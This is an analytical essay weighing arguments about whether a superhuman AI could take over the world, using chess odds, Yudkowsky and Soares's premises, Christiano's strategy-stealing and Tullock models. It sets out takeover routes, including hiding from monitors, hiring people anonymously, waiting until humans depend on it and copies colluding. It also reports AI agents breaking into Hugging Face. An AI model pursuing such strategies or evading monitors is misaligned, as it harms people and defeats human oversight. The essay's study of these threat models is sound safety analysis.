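In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, neuroscientist Erik Hoel uses ceilings on skill to argue against fears of AI takeover. He supposes an AI is a hundred times as intelligent as a person at everything people do. He writes that even an unpractised chess player like himself could easily beat it if it had only a king and pawns against a full set of pieces. In the strategy game StarCraft, he thinks a 30-second head start would probably let great human players beat it consistently. He expects intelligence to matter less as games get more complex, because noise builds up and numbers and position matter more.

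Hoel then imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent must defeat every nation without dying. He thinks no strategy can win it consistently, and asks how an agent could conquer the world if it cannot predict next week's weather. He argues that people overrate intelligence because they have watched it at work in fixed contests, where everything else was equal. People who fear a superhuman AI think instead that fixed contests hide how powerful intelligence is.

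Some chess positions certainly have no winning line, but that can mean they are lost in theory or lost in practice. A position is lost in theory if the opponent has a winning answer to every move, and lost in practice only if the actual opponent will find enough of those answers. Leela starts its queen-odds games in positions that are almost certainly lost in theory, and it still beats most of the people it plays because they fail to find the answers. A king and eight pawns, worth 8 points of material against 39, would probably be lost in practice against anyone who has played a few dozen games. Experiments are needed to find out which smaller handicaps are lost in practice, and in odds chess better training changed the answer considerably within two years. Hoel cites no games to support his figure of 30 seconds.

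Hoel's weather argument is weaker than it looks. A reader commented on the essay that nobody needs a forecast for a plan that works in any weather. Hoel could fairly answer that conquering the world is unlikely to be such a plan, but then the difficulty comes from the plan rather than from chaos.

Conquer the World also assumes a fixed contest. Hoel compares the AI to a StarCraft player who has one worker while the opponent's bases cover the whole map. Those bases will never change sides, but when Cortés landed with a few hundred men in territory that other people held, some of them joined him. Hoel's name for the problem also fits the assumption poorly. He takes it from the Kobayashi Maru, a Star Trek training exercise that cadets are supposed to be unable to win, which Captain Kirk beats by secretly reprogramming the simulator.

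Another possible reply to Hoel is that an abler agent would avoid getting into a hopeless position. Good chess players rarely have to save a lost endgame, because they see it coming and decline the trade that would lead to it. If that holds generally, no-win positions may do little to restrain the abler side even if they are common.

The reply assumes that the agent can influence where it starts. Suppose 90 per cent of starting positions are unwinnable. An agent that can inspect ten independent positions and pick one will find a winnable one 65 per cent of the time, rising to 99.5 per cent with fifty positions. An agent that starts from a random position has a 10 per cent chance of a winnable start, however intelligent it is. If its opponent picks the position, it has almost no chance. Leela is very good at avoiding bad trades, but it can't refuse to start without its queen, because its challengers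 set up the board.

An agent in a bad starting position can sometimes wait for a better one, and to do that it only has to survive. The same reader thought an AI would find surviving much easier than conquering the world, and doubted that it would have much reason to attempt conquest. Waiting helps only if the position improves, and it does not improve for a player who is a queen down in a chess endgame. Outside chess, the opponent may improve the agent's position. Another reader expected people to hand over more and more decisions to AI systems until they could no longer manage without them, which would put humans in the no-win position.

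## Does the argument carry over to a superhuman AI?

Hoel gave his hypothetical AI a fixed contest, Conquer the World, and concluded that it would lose. The first step in the best-known argument that a superhuman AI would win is to reject the fixed contest. This argument comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with MIRI's president, Nate Soares. In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, Collier complains that Yudkowsky and Soares do not fully explain their premises, so it helps to number them.

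1. A conflict with a superhuman AI would take place in a rich domain and not in a fixed contest.
2. In a rich domain, an abler agent finds options that its opponents cannot list in advance.
3. It could act on those options before anyone stopped it.
4. Its opponents could neither copy those options nor block them.

Therefore fixed-contest models understate its advantage.

Yudkowsky set out the ideas behind the first two premises on Arbital, a website for explaining technical subjects. The book supplies most of the support for the other two. In this argument, the AI is the more capable side but starts as the smaller one, because people own the power stations, factories and armies.

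The conclusion is weaker than the book's title. A model that gives the AI a 1 per cent chance of winning when the true figure is 5 per cent understates the AI's advantage, but people still win 19 times in 20. The conclusion also depends on all four premises being true. Someone who thinks each premise is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should think there is only a 41 per cent chance that all four are true.

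An AI might also win without choosing the contest. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* treats a large number of AIs that have no bodies and work over the internet as a danger in itself. With enough copies and computers, the AI would become the larger side, and an ordinary force-ratio model would give it the better odds.

### Logical chess and real chess

A domain is rich if people cannot search its options well enough to find the best ones, and cannot use its known rules to exclude outcomes. Yudkowsky, in *Logical game*, explains this with two kinds of chess. In *logical chess*, the universe contains only the board and two players, and the rules of chess are its laws of physics. In real-world chess, a player can also bribe the opponent, drug him, shoot him or rearrange the pieces while he looks away. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* adds annoying the opponent,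 paying the referee, and sabotaging the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. A chess rating measures skill at something close to logical chess, because arbiters try to disallow wins obtained by such methods.

According to the same page, people should assign at least a one in three chance that a superintelligence is *cognitively uncontainable*, meaning that they cannot foresee all the strategies it might use. This estimate applies to any superintelligence with more options than a machine that only reports what mathematicians could prove from the standard axioms of set theory. It is much more cautious than the "almost all" in the title.

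Engineers might reply that they can make the domain narrow again. Leela plays chess far better than any person, but it can only send chess moves. Yudkowsky's example of how everything interacts supports their reply. A pebble thrown on Earth exerts a gravitational pull on the Moon, so no real system is strictly isolated, but nobody can steer the Moon by throwing pebbles. The engineers would only need to deny the AI any channel it can use, not isolate it completely.

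It is hard to be sure that no such channel is open. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. A company that wants an AI to write software, send emails and order laboratory supplies also has to open many channels on purpose. It therefore seems safe to assume Premise 1 for AI systems in ordinary commercial use, but much less safe for a machine that can only answer yes or no.

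Even if the domain is rich, its richness may not favour the abler side. The real world differs from chess partly in ways that help weaker players, since it contains more luck, more arenas and more potential allies. In the earlier example, where chance settled 40 per cent of games, even a perfect player won only 80 per cent of them. These differences bear on a worry that Timothy B. Lee describes in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, that other mental tasks will turn out like chess, where computers matched people and then far surpassed them. Premise 1 gives good reason to distrust a forecast from a fixed contest, but whether that forecast is too high or too low depends on the other three premises.

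### Options that nobody would recognise

Nobody could have predicted every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, without playing at least as well as it did. A weaker player could still have predicted losing to it. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* starts from this kind of unpredictability and then describes a stronger kind, in which the agent knows facts that its opponents don't, so they would fail to recognise its winning strategy even if they saw it in advance.

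In the example, someone in the 11th century wants to cool a house. He could understand a plan to run cold river water over the walls. If he saw a sketch of an air conditioner, without an explanation or a working machine, he would have no reason to think it better than the river. An air conditioner works because a fluid absorbs heat as it evaporates indoors and releases that heat outdoors, where a compressor and a coil turn the fluid back into liquid. He doesn't know this, and he couldn't learn it by studying the sketch for longer.

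Experts can misjudge a winning strategy even when they know all the rules. In remarks on AlphaGo published by the Future of Life Institute, Yudkowsky recalls that human professionals thought some of its moves were mistakes. They expected a strong player to build a visible lead in territory early, but AlphaGo's designers had rewarded it only for winning.

The main problem with premise 2 is that options nobody can foresee may not exist. Arbital itself grants that a program that searches in odd places can be unpredictable and still be less competent than a person. Hoel goes further in The Intrinsic Perspective, writing that people lack vastly more efficient solutions to most of their problems because none exist, not because people aren't intelligent enough to find them.

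Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten (2025) gives the usual reply, that a chimpanzee in a tree might feel safe from humans because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. But we choose such examples knowing how things turned out. An 11th-century alchemist could equally have predicted that a thousand years of progress would let us make cheap gold from lead, and people still can't do so. History gives strong evidence that surprising options exist in general, but much weaker evidence that one exists for a particular goal with the resources an AI would have at the start.

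Suppose one plan in a million works. A person who checks a thousand plans has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding one that does, while an AI that checks a million has a 63 per cent chance, and one that checks ten million is almost certain to succeed. If there is an even chance that no plan works at all, the first two figures halve to 0.05 and 32 per cent, and no amount of searching can raise the AI's chance above 50 per cent, because it can find a working plan only if one exists.

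AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, accepts this condition. It compares a superintelligence to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. A weaker player cannot predict Carlsen's moves, but Carlsen will still find better moves than the weaker player would. The website says this argument only matters if the space of possible strategies is large and complex. It considers the real world complex enough, which is plausible. But confidence in Carlsen also rests on his record over thousands of games, and no superhuman AI has a record of conflicts with people.

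Most of the options on AISafety.info's list are familiar: making money, persuading people, breaking into computers, copying itself and designing weapons. A superhuman AI might not need unfamiliar ones. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, rediscovered many openings that people had used for centuries, and it won mainly by doing familiar things more accurately. If a superhuman AI won in the same way, premise 2 would be partly false, because people could have listed its options in advance. A model that counted only resources would still understate the AI's chances, as a count of soldiers understated Japan's chances in 1905.

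### Acting before anyone can respond

*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reports that the book compares the conflict to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The mismatch is partly one of speed, since computer chips switch far faster than neurons normally fire. In an interview, Soares describes AIs that think 10,000 times faster than people, copy themselves and build their own infrastructure (The Great Simplification, *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript*, 2025). OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to identify its own agents as the likely source, which is about 246 years of thinking at 10,000 times human speed.

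Thinking is only part of most projects, though. Concrete has to set, cells have to grow, and supplies take time to arrive. Suppose a project would take human scientists ten years. The AI does the thinking 10,000 times faster, but some share of the work is physical and takes as long as it usually would. The table combines the resulting project length with the monthly risk of discovery from the earlier calculation about delay.

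| Share of the work that must wait | Time the AI needs | Chance it stays hidden at 3% risk a month | At 10% risk a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 years | 16% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1 year | 69% | 28% |
| 1% | 37 days | 96% | 88% |

Making the AI think a million times faster would hardly change any of these figures. The share that must wait matters far more, and much of the disagreement over premise 3 is about how large that share is. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to cut it by simulating experiments, extracting everything it can from existing data, and building technology with enough margin to work despite what it doesn't know. They also expect it to use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. Kraus agrees the gains could be very large, but doubts they would make the hardest inventions easy. The book's own example of such an invention is self-reproducing microscopic factories,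 and a system only somewhat smarter than people might struggle with those for a long time.

People have more control over the risk of discovery. Kraus suggests that cheap language models could continuously read a more advanced system's memory, outputs and emails, and that companies could treat it as a warning sign if a model began to reason in a language nobody could interpret. He also finds the book's main story too convenient for its AI, Sable. Sable can solve one of the hardest problems in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing. Intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years. Investigators did trace the July attack to AI agents, which supports Kraus, but those agents were not superhuman and hundreds of them took part. A system good at hiding might have left much less evidence.

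Discovery helps only if people can then act on it, and at first they probably could. According to The Spectator, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a new superintelligence would probably need humans to keep it working. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls AI *self-sufficient* once it has the mines, factories, chip plants and robots to keep growing even if a plague killed every human. An AI that killed everyone before that point would soon stop running. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, a forum post, adds that a data centre of several hundred megawatts is much harder to move than software because it needs land, cooling, transformers, a grid connection and usually many permits.

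An AI could address this by hiring people. AISafety.info gives the example of Satoshi Nakamoto, the anonymous inventor of Bitcoin, who made billions without anyone needing to know whether he was human. The staff of a power station don't need to know who ultimately pays them either. Hiring anonymously makes it easier for an AI to depend on people without their consent, but it doesn't speed up building a chip industry. An AI that had to stay hidden until it was self-sufficient would probably be in the position described in the first row of the table, or a worse one.

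A superhuman AI would be better placed if it didn't need to hide. People might connect it to the grid, the factories and the mines because it ran them well. Its dependence on people is therefore a serious obstacle to an early, secret attempt, but a much smaller one if it waits until they depend on it.

### Whether people could keep up

The web page accompanying "We'd Lose", the sixth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs "a dicey affair". Malo Bourgon of MIRI said on the podcast *Clearer Thinking* that an AI as far above people as people are above ants could probably gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. He may well be right about a gap that large, but Premise 4 is more doubtful if the gap is smaller or if people have AI systems of their own.

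The computer scientists Barak and Edelman made the second point in 2022, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. In a chess tournament a person has to play alone, but in a real conflict people would use every tool they had, including other AI systems. They call an AI *short-term* if its work can be judged on its own merits, like a bridge design or a piece of software, and *long-term* if it plans strategies that only pay off over years. They think the relevant contest is between a long-term AI and people helped by short-term AI. They compare it to competition between a company run entirely by AI and one with AI engineers but a human chief executive.

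They argue that people will lose control only if someone builds a powerful long-term AI and it is so much more useful that anyone who refuses to use it falls badly behind. They doubt it will be that useful, because a sophisticated weather forecast loses its advantage over a simple rule as it looks further ahead, and they expect the same of long plans in business and politics.

Barak and Edelman take their evidence about people from army entrance tests taken by Swedish men. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. If raw intelligence were the key to long-range decisions, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent, or about 3 standard deviations above average.

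The Swedish data can't support so strong a conclusion. The test gives scores from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so even a group of executives who all got top marks would average only 2 standard deviations above the mean. The executives' scores also rise with company size, from 5.8 for the smallest firms in the table to 6.2 and then 6.7, as one would expect if intelligence helped. And differences between Swedes provide little evidence about a system far outside the human range.

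The point about forecasting is stronger, though constant correction can partly make up for poor forecasts, as it does for a cyclist. A comment at Understanding AI gives the example of fusion reactors, where very fast but fairly simple controllers hold a plasma that would otherwise disperse within milliseconds. Fast control, good prediction and strong intervention can partly replace one another, so a long-term AI might do well by correcting its course every few minutes, without planning years ahead. However, people with fast short-term AI could do the same, so this weakens Barak and Edelman's reason without showing that the long-term AI would win.

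Chess offers some evidence on both sides. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and an engine consistently beat engines playing alone. No major tournament of that kind seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the person no longer adds anything. But anyone allowed to consult a strong engine could beat Leela when it starts without its queen; the players in Jerusalem were not allowed to. So people can keep up with a superhuman player by using another one, but only if they follow its recommendations.

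The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave this idea a general form in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from game theory. If the second player in noughts and crosses had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, since an extra move never hurts. The second player therefore cannot have a winning strategy. Christiano considers an *unaligned* AI, one with goals its makers did not intend. He assumes that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the distant future, a group of people with similar resources has a comparable strategy that would gain them similar influence. If that is true, an AI that starts with 1 per cent of the world's resources should end with about 1 per cent of the influence.

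Christiano lists ways the assumption could fail. The most important is that alignment may be too hard. Building a very capable AI would then be a good strategy for an AI but a bad one for people, because the AI they built wouldn't act in their interests. People are also physically fragile in ways that computers are not, so they can't copy a strategy such as releasing a deadly virus. They may care less about the distant future than an AI does, though Christiano thinks this would give the AI only a one-time advantage. In a comment, he added that some people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because they thought it was a good idea at the time.

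An exception that keeps working matters far more than one that works once. If the AI has 1 per cent of all resources and doubles its holdings once, its share rises to about 2 per cent. If its holdings instead grow 10 per cent a year relative to everyone else's, it owns half of all resources after about 48 years. If they double each year relative to everyone else's, it reaches half in under seven years.

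Wei Dai, who has written widely on AI alignment, raised a more basic objection in the comments under Christiano's post: people cannot steal a strategy they do not understand. The air conditioner example suggests a partial answer, since the man in the 11th century fails to recognise it only because nobody explains it or switches it on. Barak and Edelman point out that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, and that undergraduates now learn the quantum mechanics that took generations of physicists to discover. A trustworthy AI could find the strategy and explain it. But some strategies may have no short explanation, like a chess sacrifice that works only because there is a different reply to each of thousands of defences. People would then have to take the AI's advice on trust.

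Christiano answered that the AI working for people would also be very capable, and could identify valuable resources as well as the unaligned AIs could. Its owners would not need to understand the details as long as they stayed in control. Premise 4 then depends entirely on alignment. If people can build AI systems that reliably work for them, they can probably copy or block most of what a hostile one does, but otherwise their best systems may work against them.

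Yudkowsky and Soares expect the second outcome. When critics suggest that billions of AI agents could resist a single superintelligence, they reply that people would not know how to steer those agents, which might cooperate and leave people out. Kraus thinks alignment could be good enough to prevent that without being perfect. The earlier arithmetic about 20 fronts applies with the roles reversed, because one informer among 20 AI systems is enough to expose a plot. The plot is hard to keep secret if the systems decide independently, but much easier if they are copies of one model and all decide alike.

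Copying an opponent's methods takes means as well as knowledge. The Mexica could see the Spaniards' horses and steel, but they could not build up a cavalry or a steel industry in the two years before their city fell. Learning how an attack works also doesn't help a side that has already lost.

### A model of the larger game

A game theorist could object that choosing the game is itself a move in a larger game. Bribing a referee, cancelling a match and picking the surface of a tennis court are all moves. If chess leaves such moves out, the answer is to define a larger game that includes them and rate the players at that. On this view, the more capable side never escapes the model, and the original model merely left out some of its moves. The calculation with ten arenas worked this way, because the ordinary formula was sufficient once the gap in every arena was known.

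This is logically correct, but a model needs either a list of moves or a record of results, and the larger game has neither. The premises about rich domains are largely a claim that nobody can write the list. An Elo rating can be calculated without one, but only from the wins and losses of games that have been played.

In Yudkowsky's short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025), a club player insists that no single number could describe his style. Another character, Tessa, answers that an Elo rating only requires results to be mostly transitive, however complex his thinking is. In a passage quoted in apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (2025), she describes the gap between two players as many small differences in skill, weighted across the positions likely to arise when they play. If the positions change, so do the weights, and nobody knows what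 positions would arise in a conflict between people and a superhuman AI.

Another remark in the story is in some tension with premise 2. A visiting chess master tells the club player that one person can simply be better than another at chess because chess is smaller than the Earth, and that outside chess the club player surely knows many things the master does not. Between two people, a wider domain makes it less likely that one is better at everything. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by defining a superintelligence as better than every human at almost every mental task. It is a separate question whether anyone will build such a system, and the abilities of current systems are still uneven across tasks.

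Measuring a rating in the larger game would take many contests. For two evenly matched players who never draw, it takes about 46 games to estimate the rating gap to within 100 points with 95 per cent confidence. Chess players can play that many blitz games in a weekend, but nobody could run 46 takeover attempts against the world, and one successful attempt might make further attempts impossible.

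The alternative is to guess the formula. Suppose people hold 99 units of resources, the AI holds 1, and the AI's skill makes its unit as effective as *a* of the people's units. The Tullock function then gives the AI a chance of winning of *a*/(*a* + 99).

| How effective each of the AI's units is (a) | The AI's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 91% |

A model of the larger game can give any answer, depending on the value chosen for *a*. The whole disagreement is now about that value, and chess gives little help in choosing it. Even in chess, the rating value of a queen more than halved as programs and conditions changed. A larger model would suffice if someone could fit it, but until then it is only a clear way to state an opinion.

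### What would count as evidence

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise the book for its lack of evidence. They also complain that people worried about AI have no standard argument to answer, and they treat the book as the nearest thing to one. Their complaint has some merit. If each failed prediction only means that the real danger is something nobody has imagined, no result could count against the argument. The absence of a takeover so far doesn't count against it either, because neither side expects one before superhuman AI exists.

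The individual premises are easier to test than the conclusion. To test premise 2, researchers could ask models of different ability for plans to reach a harmless but difficult goal, such as getting into a sealed test network, and have experts rate every plan before anyone ran it. If a growing share of successes came from plans the experts had called hopeless as the models got stronger, that would be evidence for strong uncontainability. If the experts still recognised nearly all the winning plans, even from models that far outperformed the experts themselves, that would suggest that superior ability mostly means doing familiar things well. *Astral Codex Ten* tried something similar by testing an AI at GeoGuessr, a game of working out where a photograph was taken. The game suits this kind of test because people have a strong sense of what a photograph can't reveal.

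Such a test can change someone's estimate a lot. Suppose someone gives premise 2 a 20 per cent chance of being true, and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that experts would miss many winning plans if it is true and a 30 per cent chance if it is false. If experts do miss many, the estimate should rise to 43 per cent. If they miss few, it should fall to about 3 per cent.

Researchers could also test directly whether fixed-contest models understate the advantage. They could rate a set of AI systems at one game, then let the same systems choose the time limit or the arena, and later let them trade, form alliances and recruit. If the argument is right, the abler systems will beat the forecast from their original ratings, and by a wider margin as they get more choices. If the results instead move closer to even, that would favour Hoel.

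For premise 3, a company could measure how long its monitors take to notice a test model told to hide, and how much of a real research project consists of waiting. Barak and Edelman's thought experiment about the two companies could become a real test of premise 4, starting with simulated firms. They would expect the AI-run firm to have little advantage, least of all in decisions whose results take years to appear. Nobody has tested AI over anything close to that long. Even METR's highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is only about seven working weeks.

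Yudkowsky and Soares object to all such tests because an AI that people can safely test is weak enough to be stopped, and they think it may behave quite differently from the first one that can't be. They compare relying on these tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it worked on Earth. Kraus replies that they never make clear why there should be such a clean break. If ability grows smoothly, results from one generation of models should give a fair idea of the next. Researchers can check this too, by publishing a forecast for each new model before testing it. A long run of accurate forecasts would be evidence against a sudden break, though it could not rule one out.
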